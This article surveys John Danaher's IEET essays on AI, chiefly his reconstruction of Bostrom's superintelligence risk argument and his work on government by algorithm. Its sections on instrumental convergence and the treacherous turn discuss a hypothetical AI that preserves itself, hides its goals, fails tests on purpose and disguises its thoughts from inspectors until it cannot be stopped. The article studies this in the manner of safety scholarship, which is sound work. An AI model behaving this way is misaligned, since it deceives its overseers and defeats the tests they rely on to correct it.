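# John Danaher's essays on AI, robots and automation at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

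## John Danaher, the IEET and the republished essays

John Danaher is an Irish legal scholar and philosopher who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), robots and automation. Much of this writing first appeared on Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. From at least April 2013, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small American think tank, republished many of the posts on its website, ieet.org. In the essays, Danaher asks whether a machine far more intelligent than any human would threaten humanity, whether government by algorithm can be legitimate, whether it would be wrong to build robot servants or sex robots, and what happens to people when machines take over their work. Most of the essays set out someone else's argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, then test the premises one at a time.

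### The institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James J. Hughes founded the institute in 2004, according to the IEET's *2022 Progress Report 2023 Plans* (2022). Its outlook is called technoprogressivism, the view that technology can improve human life if societies regulate its risks and share its benefits. The IEET asks that technologies be safe and equitably distributed.

Hughes, the executive director, gave a franker history in a letter to supporters published by the IEET (2016). The founders wanted a left-of-centre think tank that would work with the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. They kept the word "transhumanism" out of the name so that intellectuals outside the movement could take part without taking on its stigma and quarrels. The institute argued against futurists who were libertarians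 or who thought politics irrelevant. It also argued to progressive movements that new technology could be liberating if it was well regulated and widely available.

The institute published essays and news on its website and ran a peer-reviewed electronic journal, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The IEET (2014) counted more than 1,000 articles on its blog that year, or close to three a day. Hughes put its budget at a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year, for an agenda that needed millions. He said its policy was to promote people's work enthusiastically and expect little in return. Finished blog posts by an academic who wrote often must have suited the institute well.

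The institute had no single position on AI. Reducing catastrophic risks was one of its five early programmes. Hughes credited Bostrom's later work at the Future of Humanity Institute with putting AI risk on the international agenda, but in the same letter he referred to the IEET's own "critique of apocalyptic and anti-political AI risk work". Danaher's essays on superintelligence appeared on the website of an organisation whose two founders had taken rather different approaches to the subject.

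### Danaher and the affiliate scholars

Danaher lectured in law at Keele University in England from 2011 to 2014 and moved to Galway in July 2014. According to the University of Galway, the subjects he teaches there include contract law and critical thinking for lawyers. He produces a podcast with the same title as the blog. His books address some of the same topics as the essays. He co-edited *Robot Sex* (2017) and wrote *Automation and Utopia* (2019), about human flourishing in a world without work.

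Danaher's formal tie to the institute was the title of affiliate scholar. The IEET started its affiliate scholars programme in July 2010 with six charter members, including a doctoral student working on enhancement and disability, a privacy advocate and the chief executive of a health-services company. It said it wanted a closer relationship with scholars whose work it admired and wanted to promote. *New Affiliate Scholars* (Messerly, 2014) reported the appointment of two more, the philosopher Messerly and the activist Amon Twyman. By September 2015 the IEET had announced that four of its own writers had accepted the title, including the sociologist Steve Fuller and the podcaster Nikola Danaylov.

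Danaher was an affiliate scholar by December 2015, and the IEET now lists him among its Fellows. In his 2016 letter, Hughes named Danaher as one of several rising public intellectuals whom the IEET had been able to promote. He also named him, with the writers Marshall Brain and Mark Walker, as someone whose work on technological unemployment and a basic income the institute had championed. Technological unemployment is lasting job loss caused by machines that do the work more cheaply or better than people.

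### From the blog to ieet.org

The oldest known republished essay, on robot servants, ran at the IEET on 23 April 2013. The editors seem to have changed the essays little. For example, the IEET's January 2014 copy of "Rule by Algorithm?" still includes a sentence in which Danaher explains what "this blog post" is about.

The IEET usually republished Danaher's blog essays after a short delay. On 25 November 2016 he gave a talk at Edinburgh University on algocracy, government in which computer algorithms make or heavily constrain public decisions. That month he posted a much longer version on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), having partly rewritten the conclusion after hearing the audience's comments. The IEET republished it on 5 December. In that copy Danaher still directs readers to the blog for an index of his writing on algocracy.

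The institute took longer to republish Philosophical Disquisitions' *Algocracy and other Problems with Big Data (Series Index)* (2014), which Danaher posted on 17 October 2014 and the institute reproduced on 15 January 2015. Danaher kept adding to the original, which now has sixteen entries, compared with ten in the institute's copy. The additions include his own scheme for classifying algorithmic decision procedures and a video of a talk at Maynooth University. The blog is therefore a better source for his current thinking on a subject than the ieet.org copies, which show what he thought at the time.

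The institute mostly ran full essays by Danaher, but it also published other items by or about him. It posted a podcast, *John Danaher on "Will the Future be Ruled by Algorithm?"*, on 18 November 2014. In March 2016, it announced in a short news item that the Irish Research Council had funded his project on "The Threat of Algocracy and the Transhumanist Project".

The IEET also carried notices of academic papers, which could be substantial. Danaher began a series of posts on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, published on Philosophical Disquisitions on 27 July 2014. He then wrote a journal paper on one part of Bostrom's case, and on 13 May 2015 the IEET carried his summary of it, which is long enough to stand as an essay. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala had told Danaher on the social network Google Plus that the paper unfairly pressed an extreme reading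 of Bostrom. In the summary, Danaher conceded that he had pushed things too far, then explained why he thought the main argument survived. The paper does not include this concession, so the summary is useful to anyone citing the paper on that point.

### Numbered premises

In these essays, Danaher does what philosophers call argument reconstruction. He restates an author's prose as a short list of numbered statements, arranged so that the last follows from the others. If the conclusion does follow, anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one premise, so a critic has to say which one and why. A critic who neither disputes a premise nor finds a gap in the reasoning has not refuted the argument, however strong the objection sounds.

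Danaher's 2013 essay on robot servants illustrates the whole procedure. He starts from a paper by the philosopher Steve Petersen, who holds that creating artificial persons to serve people could be permissible. Petersen claims that robots could be persons, that people could design them as dedicated servants, and that this would not wrong the robots. Danaher grants the first two claims for the sake of argument, noting that others dispute them, and focuses on the third. He sets out the case for it as three premises and a conclusion, all numbered.

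Danaher then sets out three objections, numbered (5) to (7), and identifies which part of the argument each one targets. Two target premise (1). The third targets the conclusion, on the ground that accepting it would have bad effects on how people treat each other. Petersen's replies, with some glosses by Danaher, are numbered (8) to (10). A reader can trace each reply to the objection it answers and to the line of the argument in dispute.

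Danaher finds the argument "provocative, iconoclastic, and somewhat appealing", but says he shares some of Petersen's own unease about it. He reaches no verdict and declines to make the case for robot slaves "just yet".

The second example is "Rule by Algorithm?" (Danaher 2014), a response to an article on data-mining and democracy that the technology critic Evgeny Morozov had published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2013. Morozov writes as a polemicist, and Danaher remarks that the structure of the argument is hard to see. Danaher recasts it in "a more formal garb" with two premises, a normative one about what legitimate democratic government requires and a factual, predictive one about what reliance on algorithms does to citizens.

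The split matters because the premises need different kinds of support. The first rests on moral and political argument, and Danaher judges it reasonably sound. He expects more controversy over the second, which depends on evidence about technology, and admits that he does not know much about how programmers write modern algorithms. He also adds a claim that Morozov left unstated, that democratic government of this sort is desirable other things being equal, and notes that defenders of rule by algorithm could reply that other things are not equal.

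A critic who refutes Danaher's numbered version of an argument may have refuted only his reading of the author. The reconstructions also leave material out. At the end of the Petersen essay, Danaher says that he passed over some digressions and sub-arguments for brevity. The method also suits arguments that already have a logical structure. Danaher presents Morozov's call to "sabotage" the data economy as a list of proposals, and his doubts about them are looser and more practical. He thinks they are too idealistic if capitalism and bureaucracy are as strong as Morozov believes.

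Danaher explained his aim in the preface to the index, which the institute reprinted with "Rule by Algorithm?" in January 2015. He asks readers to imagine a world in which every object at home, at work and in the street feeds data to algorithms, which in turn feed automated systems of control. He acknowledges that most of the posts concern the risks of such a world, including those to democratic legitimacy and traditional jobs, but adds, "I am not a technophobe -- quite the contrary in fact." He is interested in the arguments people make about technology. He likes to break them into their components and test them, and he sometimes agrees that the risks are serious and sometimes does not.

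The ten entries in the reprinted index largely support this. Nine start from other people's work, including three that discuss the legal scholar Tal Zarsky and two that discuss Steve Mann, an advocate of "sousveillance", the monitoring of the authorities by ordinary people. The tenth summarizes Danaher's own article on sex work and automation. Danaher also sometimes gives his opinion. He calls some of Mann's arguments naive, and he thinks the case for expecting technological unemployment is flawed but strong enough to take seriously. The Petersen essay's lack of a verdict is therefore not a rule he follows everywhere, but it would be a bigger mistake to assume that he believes every argument he lays out, since his aim is to present the arguments well.

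### The essays among the IEET's other writing

In January 2015 the institute gave its editor's choice award for 2014 to three articles, chosen for writing and conceptual analysis "contributing to transhumanism and technoprogressivism". "Rule by Algorithm?" came first, though the most-visited article of the year was "2014 Was a Good Year: Better Than You Remember", by the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. The editors' choice is a little surprising given the terms of the award, because Danaher closes the essay by doubting that human enhancement, which is central to transhumanist hopes, could protect people from rule by algorithm. The editors quoted that passage in their announcement.

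According to the IEET (2015), Danaher's articles drew 209,541 hits in 2015, more than those of any other writer on the site and about a quarter more than those of the runner-up, managing editor Hank Pellissier. Hits count page visits, so they don't measure how many people read to the end or came for AI in particular. All the institute's articles on AI drew 610,853 hits that year, fewer than those on technoprogressivism, health, psychology and several other categories.

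Much of the writing published alongside Danaher's essays was different in kind. In January 2014 the site ran *Life in the 2050s*, a forecast by the futurist Dick Pelletier (2014) that became the 29th most-viewed article of that year. Pelletier looked forward to non-biological brains that would improve human life and medicine that would bring indefinite lifespans within reach. Tery Spataro, whose essay ranked one place lower, treated the merging of humans and machines as inevitable but worried about the consequences. Spataro argued that driverless vehicles could put taxi, bus and delivery drivers out of work, and that technological experimentation needed legal and ethical safeguards before it caused damage no one could repair.

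Both writers described a future and invited readers to share their hope or alarm about it. Danaher usually asked the narrower question of whether a given argument for hope or alarm holds up. Some contributors to the institute's journal took an approach closer to his, and the journal also published critical discussions of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The essays also had readers with no connection to the institute. On LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, a member posted Danaher's own list of everything he had written on robotics and AI, with a short description of each post. The list includes two successive attempts to map the debate about the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might improve itself explosively. The first map had three main theses and the second had two. The list also includes the essays on robot servants and sex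 robots and the series on Bostrom. Some readers replied at length to the entry on sex work. In a separate LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's book, a participant quoted Danaher's review and disagreed with it.

The LessWrong list came from Danaher's page, so it is evidence of interest in his writing more than of the institute's reach. The P2P Foundation, an organisation devoted to peer-to-peer cooperation, has a wiki entry for Danaher's *Rule by Algorithm, Big Data and the Threat of Algocracy* that gives the essay's ieet.org address, which is a small sign of the institute's reach.

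## Danaher's analysis of the case that superintelligence threatens humanity

Danaher discusses superintelligence most fully in his 2014 series of six posts on Bostrom's book. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In the series index, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014), Danaher says he had read large parts of the book but not all of it, and cared more about understanding Bostrom's arguments than about criticising them. The IEET republished the second and fourth posts, while the first and third are on Danaher's blog. The last two deal with limiting an AI's capabilities and choosing its motivations, according to his list in *The Philosophy of Intelligence Explosions and Advanced Robotics*.

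### The argument in six steps

Bostrom does not set out his case formally. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), Danaher reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence, because it is first, could gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence (the first mover thesis).
2. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
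3. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence is likely to pursue certain sub-goals that help with nearly all goals, including the open-ended acquisition of resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
4. So the first superintelligence may be able to decide the future of life on Earth, could easily have goals unlike any human's, and would probably have reason to keep acquiring resources.
5. Human bodies contain useful resources, such as atoms, and people need many other resources to survive.
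6. So the first superintelligence might have both the means and a motive to act in ways that wipe out humanity.

The machine takes what people are made of, or what they live on, because it has a use for it, not out of malice. The conclusion is about what could happen, and Danaher calls the argument highly speculative. He does not examine the first mover thesis, because Bostrom defends it in an earlier chapter that the series does not cover.

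### Intelligence and final goals

The orthogonality thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines it as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. On these definitions, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent goal of becoming unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

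In the first post, on Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher compares this definition with the economist's idea of rationality. A philosopher might call a man irrational if his great desire is to count every blade of grass in the world, while an economist would ask only whether he pursues it consistently.

Danaher then raises what he calls the motivating belief objection, which is that some true beliefs may move anyone who holds them to act. If there are objective moral facts, and believing them is motivating in this way, a machine clever enough to discover them would behave morally, so it could not have just any goal. Danaher adds that this is reassuring only if the moral truth favours human beings.

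The objection fails if David Hume was right about motivation. On the Humean theory, beliefs alone never move anyone to act; an agent also needs a desire. A machine could believe that killing people is wrong and still have no desire to avoid doing wrong. Bostrom thinks the theory supports orthogonality, but he does not rely on it. He argues that a strong enough standing desire would override any motivating belief, and that a machine might become extremely intelligent without acquiring motivating beliefs. He also suggests that engineers might build a machine with nothing in it that clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

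Danaher expects a committed moral realist to reject the point about overriding desires on the grounds that moral beliefs override everything else. He finds it harder to answer the suggestion that intelligence might not bring moral knowledge, since a machine needs accurate beliefs about the things it manipulates but perhaps not about right and wrong. He has no reply to the idea of a mind without beliefs or desires, though he finds such a mind hard to imagine.

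Danaher is somewhat inclined towards a version of the objection himself. But because it rests on disputed philosophy and the stakes are high, he concludes that people should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true. That is sensible advice for engineers, but it isn't evidence for the thesis. Danaher also says he had not read the longer defence by Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, *General Purpose Intelligence*, which argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

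In November 2014, a weekly LessWrong reading group on Bostrom's book, run by the researcher Katja Grace, reproduced the post's discussion of the objection at length as "another view" on its page *Superintelligence 9*. Danaher had called Bostrom wise to avoid relying on Hume. One reader had "the opposite reaction", thinking the Humean theory correct and Bostrom's distance from it mostly hair-splitting. The reader argued that we can measure the strength of a motive only against other motives, so if desires could always outweigh motivating beliefs, those beliefs motivate only weakly, and Hume is close enough to right for practical purposes. This is a good point about how little separates Bostrom from Hume, but it doesn't answer a moral realist who thinks that moral beliefs motivate strongly.

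Müller and Cannon (2021) later argued that the standard argument is unsound because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that superintelligence will arrive concerns general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching goals. A defender could use the narrow sense throughout, since skill at reaching goals seems enough to make a machine powerful, whether or not it is wise.

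### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to suggest how we might predict a superintelligence's behaviour even if it could want almost anything. In the second post, which the IEET republished, Danaher explains the thesis with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "good trick" in evolution. Eyesight, for example, is useful in nearly every environment, so unrelated groups of animals have evolved it repeatedly. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to converge on good tricks in the same way.

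He lists five instrumental goals. An agent usually can't achieve its final goal if it no longer exists, so it has reason to preserve itself. It also has reason to keep that goal unchanged, since a future self with other aims wouldn't pursue it. It can usually do better by improving its own thinking and its technology, and it will need resources.

The last of these leads to the danger. Danaher notes that people often pile up money and houses for status, but Bostrom argues that a machine indifferent to status could still take more than it needs. Sufficiently advanced technology could turn almost any matter into something useful, and a machine told to maximise some quantity would have a use for all of it. Even a machine with a modest goal might take resources for backups and defences.

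Danaher mainly doubts Bostrom's claim that an agent might change its final goals so that others will trust it enough to cooperate. He suspects that such an agent would hide its real goals rather than give them up. He also notes that Bostrom's defence of orthogonality seems to need stable, overwhelming goals, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that changes its goals to secure cooperation. Bostrom's 2012 paper partly answers the first worry, because the agent it describes lets its partners verify that it has adopted the new goal, but it does not resolve the second.

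In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow later used decision theory to test the thesis, asking what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards choices that leave less to chance. But Gallow did not find better than even odds that such an agent would favour its own survival or acquire resources, which matters because the step to extinction depends on resources. Advocates of the argument still use both theses. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

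### Safety tests and the treacherous turn

Engineers could test the machine in a closed, simulated environment, often called a box, and release it only after it had behaved well many times. In the third post, Danaher treats this as an objection to the conclusion, since someone can accept every premise and still think testing would remove the danger.

Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn. A machine with hostile goals would do best to behave well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise switch it off or change it. It would pursue its real goals only when nobody could stop it. Danaher compares this to a pool player who loses a few games on purpose to attract a large bet. In Bostrom's less obvious versions, the machine might fail hard tests to hide its ability, or encourage its own destruction because it expects the engineers to build a successor with similar goals. It might also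 behave well sincerely and later discover a treacherous way of achieving its goals.

Danaher finds this plausible but thinks it has "profound epistemic costs". If a machine can always be pretending, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and people might already have built a dangerous machine without knowing it. He guesses that Bostrom, who reasons in probabilities, would take a great deal of good behaviour as strong evidence of safety, but Danaher could not find that qualification in the chapter.

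Good behaviour is some evidence that a machine is safe, but more of the same behaviour may add nothing. Suppose an engineer gives a machine a 50% chance of being safe, a 25% chance of being dangerous and unable to hide it, and a 25% chance of being dangerous and able to hide it. If the machine passes a perfect test for open misbehaviour, the second possibility is ruled out and the chance that it is safe rises to about 67%. Repeating the test a thousand times would not raise that chance further, because a safe machine and one that can hide its danger would both pass every time.

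### Programming the right goals

The other obvious reply is to give the machine a harmless goal. Danaher calls this the careful programming objection and discusses it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014), which the IEET also carried. He begins with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that human values are fragile. Dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the right person, and Yudkowsky thinks an almost correct set of values could fail as badly. Bostrom makes a similar point, describing three "malignant" ways a superintelligence can fail.

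In perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its goal in a way its programmers never imagined. Told to make people smile, it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Told to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. It may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so it only pretends to respect their intentions until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Danaher mentions that the AI researcher Richard Loosemore rejects the example because it assumes a style of AI that nobody has to build.

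In Bostrom's second kind of failure, infrastructure profusion, a machine converts everything within reach into factories or computers to pursue a goal such as maximising paperclips or settling the Riemann hypothesis (at the time a famous unsolved problem in mathematics). Programmers might try to prevent this by asking for a limited number, say a million paperclips. Bostrom replies that a sensible machine would never be completely certain that it had made a million, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If its only goal is to have made them, stopping gains it nothing, while making another paperclip or counting again makes success very slightly more probable. So it carries on, and may build an enormous computer to check its work.

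The programmers could instead tell it to stop once it is 95% sure. Bostrom's answer to this is weaker. He says only that nobody can guarantee the machine would reach 95% in a way people would find normal. This shows that something might still go wrong, but gives little reason to expect it. Grace's group discussed this in December 2014 on a page called *Superintelligence 12*, which praised Danaher's summary. One reader proposed asking the AI to make ten paperclips, then do nothing more and let the world otherwise go on as usual. The reader thought that an AI that could not understand the second half of this request could not be relied on to understand the first.

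The remaining failure Bostrom describes is mind crime, in which the harm happens inside the computer. A superintelligence might run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings, then torture or delete them. Danaher thinks this matters less to the argument than the other two failures. A member of the reading group doubted that it belonged on the list, because it would not stop actual humans from carrying on with their lives.

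Bostrom answers each objection with another possibility, however far-fetched, and still treats the risk as significant. Danaher writes, "I don't know what to make of all this," and puts off an overall verdict. He finds it hard to say how probable a scenario must be before it deserves attention, since possibilities that look outlandish now may or may not become likely once a superintelligence exists.

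### The comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher pursued the problem in his 2015 journal paper, *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Sceptical theists are philosophers who defend belief in God against the problem of evil. A standard example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow the suffering only if some greater good required it. No such good is apparent, so there probably isn't one, which counts against God's existence. Sceptical theists deny that we can infer that there is probably no such good from our failure to see one. They argue that humans understand very little about what is good or how things depend on one another, and that God may have reasons beyond our grasp.

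Danaher argues that Bostrom rejects the same kind of inference. The tester concludes that a machine is benevolent because it seems benevolent, and Bostrom replies that the machine may have plans too long-term and too clever for people to detect.

The reply creates a problem for theists because the doubt it raises is hard to keep from spreading to other beliefs. Critics ask how anyone can tell whether God is lying if nobody can tell what God would permit. They also say it undermines moral judgement. A man who finds a child tied to a tree in the woods and bleeding to death should obviously help, but a consistent sceptical theist, they argue, has to admit that for all he knows the suffering serves a greater good. Danaher leaves open whether theists can escape this conclusion and asks what people could no longer infer about machines if good behaviour were never evidence of safety.

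They could no longer trust the AI they already had. Danaher's examples are Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, either of which might have been biding its time. They also could not take the benefits of AI at face value, since a machine that helps people for years might be preparing to destroy them.

Danaher thinks the treacherous turn can be taken in two opposite ways. The argument may lead to absurdity, since engineers rely on past performance all the time and it mostly serves them well. Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet people rightly go on making plans for the morning. Or Bostrom may be right that ordinary standards of plausibility don't apply to a superintelligence. In that case he isn't worried enough, and people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing machine has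 already made its turn.

Danaher does not choose between them, and he concedes a good deal to Bostrom. He says he wants to "debug" the case for AI risk rather than mock it, and that legitimate concerns could easily survive his criticism. He accepts that the doubt affects only beliefs about AI, whereas belief in God bears on almost everything. He also points out a difference that favours Bostrom. If God made the world, everything in it is some evidence of God's intentions, but a few tests in a box reveal much less about a machine.

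The comparison depends on reading Bostrom as saying that no evidence could ever be enough. Danaher defends that reading in the paper, partly because Bostrom repeatedly raises the treacherous turn and warns against understanding it too narrowly. Danaher later admitted he had pushed this reading too far.

Even on that reading, the analogy has a weakness that Danaher does not discuss. Sceptical theists appeal to reasons that nobody can identify, while Bostrom identifies the machine's reason for behaving well, which is that passing the test gets it out of the box. People can allow for a motive like this without doubting everything else. A parole board, for example, gives less weight to a prisoner's manners at the hearing than to his conduct when he thought no guard was watching. The doubt applies when an agent can recognise a test and has reason to fake its behaviour, so it gives no particular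 reason to suspect a self-driving car that cannot make long-term plans.

Engineers can also look inside a machine, copy it, and rerun the same test under different conditions, none of which anyone can do with God. Bostrom expects a clever enough machine to realise that someone may be reading its thoughts and to disguise them, but he allows that there may be a brief moment after it thinks of deceiving people and before it hides that thought. Whether engineers could catch that moment depends on how well they can read the machine and how well it can conceal itself, and research can investigate both.

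In 2025 and 2026, developers' safety reports and outside evaluations showed that good behaviour in tests was an imperfect guide to behaviour in use, partly because some models could tell when they were being tested. Research on today's systems may also leave some risks untested. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can test in the setting that matters, where a machine is powerful enough to kill its makers.

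### Two replies in the institute's journal

The IEET's journal published two long responses to Bostrom that address Danaher's question about far-fetched possibilities more directly than he did. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher trying to build machines with general intelligence, accepts that superintelligence is probably possible and would be hard to predict. But he objects that Bostrom shows that disaster could happen and then writes as though it were likely. As an example of a possibility nobody worries about, he says that your head could in principle, under the laws of physics, reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that admires Chairman Mao.

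Goertzel applies this to each part of the case. Bostrom says that a "broad spectrum" of agents would share certain sub-goals, but nobody knows whether that means 90% of them or 0.01%. Goertzel thinks the list resembles a dog's guess that a superintelligent dog would want meat and a run in the fields. People will also build and teach a superintelligence rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and its origins will influence what it becomes. He thinks perverse instantiation is mainly a problem for machines built to maximise an explicit quantity, and less of one for machines that absorb human values by living among people. He suggests studying the treacherous turn through experiments on AIs below human level, to find out when they turn on their makers. This answers Danaher's dilemma better than either of the two answers in the paper, because it gives researchers a way to estimate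 how likely such a turn is, rather than only saying that it is possible. However, Goertzel gives no figure of his own, so his argument weakens the case for expecting doom without showing that the risk is small.

Agar (2016), a philosopher, grants Bostrom more in his reply, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He agrees that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had already decided to wipe them out, but he denies that they are likely to build one. He compares controlling AI to making a better car battery, a problem that nobody has solved but that engineers can reasonably expect to solve by carrying on with their work. He contrasts this with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past, for which no existing technology offers a starting point.

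Agar's reason is that machines will gain the ability to act in the world gradually. Watson could name Christchurch as a New Zealand city but could not plan a trip there. Agar argues that early machines with bad goals will be clumsy, so people will notice and correct them, much as parents correct a child. But correction works only while a machine is too clumsy to hide what it is doing, and Bostrom fears that machines will learn to hide their behaviour before people have finished correcting it. Agar also expects programmers to rewrite the code that causes the problem. That is harder with current AI systems, which learn most of their behaviour in training, so there is often no specific code to rewrite.

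Agar compares the risk from superintelligence to the small chance that a morning jog will cause a heart attack, which a healthy person accepts for the benefits, and he hopes that AI will help to treat cancer. The comparison is not quite fair, since joggers risk only their own lives. His stronger point concerns the first mover thesis, the premise that Danaher's series left alone. If many AIs become capable at about the same pace, none may gain a decisive advantage, and the others could restrain one that turned hostile, but only if they did not share its faults.

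## Algocracy: government by algorithm and democratic legitimacy

Danaher's essay "Rule by Algorithm?", which the IEET published on 7 January 2014, discusses software that is far weaker than a superintelligence and that governments were already using. Danaher starts from Evgeny Morozov's worry about companies and governments that collect data on what people do and then use it to steer them. For example, a phone might warn its owner against doing something unhealthy or unwise without explaining why. People accept this because it promises them slimmer waistlines, cleaner air and longer lives. Morozov calls the result "invisible barbed wire". It limits people's political and social development, but they don't notice because they still feel free to go anywhere.

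Morozov therefore thinks that privacy laws and markets in personal data do not address the main problem. Someone who sells her data at a fair price may still follow advice that she cannot question.

### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

Whether algocracy threatens democracy depends on what gives a government the right to make rules. Danaher describes three schools of thought. Instrumentalists hold that decisions are legitimate if they lead to good outcomes. Proceduralists argue that nobody knows in advance which policies are correct, so legitimacy depends on whether people can understand how decisions are made, have a say and get a fair hearing. Pluralists want both good outcomes and fair procedures.

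The political philosopher David Estlund has shown that instrumentalism can lead to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, then decisions will be more legitimate if those people make them. Estlund regards epistocracy as a threat. Everyone else would receive benefits but have no part in shaping their own lives.

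Danaher thinks Morozov has essentially the same complaint, with algorithms in place of experts. If superior knowledge justifies power, an algorithm that predicts better than any official has a claim to power too. He sets out the argument like this:

1. Legitimate democratic government requires decision-making procedures that protect freedom and autonomy, and that individuals can take part in and understand.
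2. Reliance on data-mining algorithms undermines freedom and autonomy, and prevents people from taking part in these procedures and understanding them.
3. So reliance on data-mining algorithms is a threat to democratic government.

The normative premise (1), which Danaher largely accepts, leaves open how much participation is worth. A defender of algorithms could accept it and still think that a large fall in crime would justify some loss of participation. Morozov has to show either that participation and autonomy are worth more than such gains, or that governments must not infringe them, however large the gains. Danaher thinks Morozov could argue strongly that they are worth more, but is less inclined to treat them as absolute limits.

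The factual premise, (2), has a counterexample in people who record their own sleep, diet or working hours and use the data to find out what works for them. They seem to gain control over their lives. Morozov answers that capitalism and bureaucracy will make uses imposed from above prevail, and Danaher agrees that this seems to be happening. People who track themselves also choose their own goals and can stop, whereas they can't opt out of imposed uses such as tax audits.

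Danaher is not satisfied with either remedy in the essay. Morozov wants activists to build provocative services, such as an app that shows how many people would lose their health insurance if insurers knew as much as America's National Security Agency. Danaher likes the critical spirit of this approach but thinks it is too idealistic. In a 2013 article, he had proposed countering epistocracy by improving ordinary people's thinking with drugs or implants, so that experts would have less of an advantage. But algorithms are much further ahead of people than experts are. Only enhancement radical enough to make people posthuman might close that gap, and Danaher wonders whether freedom would still mean anything to such beings.

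### An algorithm that selects tax returns

Danaher later used tax collection as an example of what algorithms can do well. Revenue agencies are often short of staff, and their officials may miss connections between separate sets of financial records. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 returns, 5,000 of them fraudulent, and can audit only 1,000. Random audits would catch about 50 frauds. Suppose experienced inspectors would catch 200 and an algorithm 400. The algorithm would also audit fewer honest people than the inspectors, 600 instead of 800.

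An inspector could have told one of those 600 people that her expenses looked high for a business like hers, and she could have replied that she had bought a van that year. But the algorithm's score may combine hundreds of factors in a way nobody can explain, so the agency can tell her only that her return resembles those of people who evaded tax. She can still show that her accounts are in order, but she can't dispute the reason she was chosen or judge, as a voter, whether the system treats people like her fairly.

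Danaher says it would not be enough for her to know that the system picks likely evaders. He argues that a government that coerces people must treat them as moral equals, so they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on, although they don't need to know every detail. This seems too demanding for audits, because an audit only begins an inquiry and tax agencies have good reason to keep even simple, human-written criteria from evaders. The argument is stronger when the score itself decides the matter, for example by stopping someone's welfare payments.

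### Transparency, bias and watching the authorities

Danaher spent much of 2014 examining possible answers to the problem. His posts on Tal Zarsky cover the arguments for and against making predictive systems transparent. Danaher was more interested in Zarsky's argument that automation could reduce implicit bias, the prejudice people act on without realising it. For example, police officers deciding whom to search may unfairly pick out members of ethnic minorities, and a computer could leave less room for such prejudice. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that expects human officials to favour it.

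Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system when they turn a task into code. But he thinks careful design might reduce this bias. If so, algorithms could improve the fairness of a procedure as well as its results, and a proceduralist would have a reason to want them.

Steve Mann's remedy is sousveillance, which would let someone in a dispute with officials produce her own recording of them instead of relying on her word. Danaher thinks this could help only when people make the decisions. The taxpayer in the example could film her whole meeting with the inspector and still learn nothing about why the algorithm chose her.

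### The 2016 paper

Danaher developed the essay into a paper and submitted it to the journal *Philosophy and Technology* in March 2015. The journal published the paper, *The Threat of Algocracy*, online on 9 January 2016, and the IEET announced it twelve days later.

*The Threat of Algocracy* attributes the earlier use of the word "algocracy" to A. Aneesh, whose 2006 book *Virtual Migration* was about labour, although the IEET's notice of a 2014 podcast credited Danaher with coining it. Aneesh distinguished markets, where prices guide what people do, from bureaucracies, where laws and regulations guide them, and algocracies, where algorithms do. Danaher connected the word with Estlund's epistocracy and the question of legitimacy. He uses it neutrally for systems in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do, including systems that humans still supervise.

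The paper also narrows the argument by dropping freedom and autonomy from the premises, which now cover only participation and comprehension. This makes the factual premise easier to defend, because people who gain control by tracking themselves are no longer a counterexample. Danaher also distinguishes the worry about opacity, that nobody can understand how a system reaches its decisions, from the more familiar worry that it collects data secretly.

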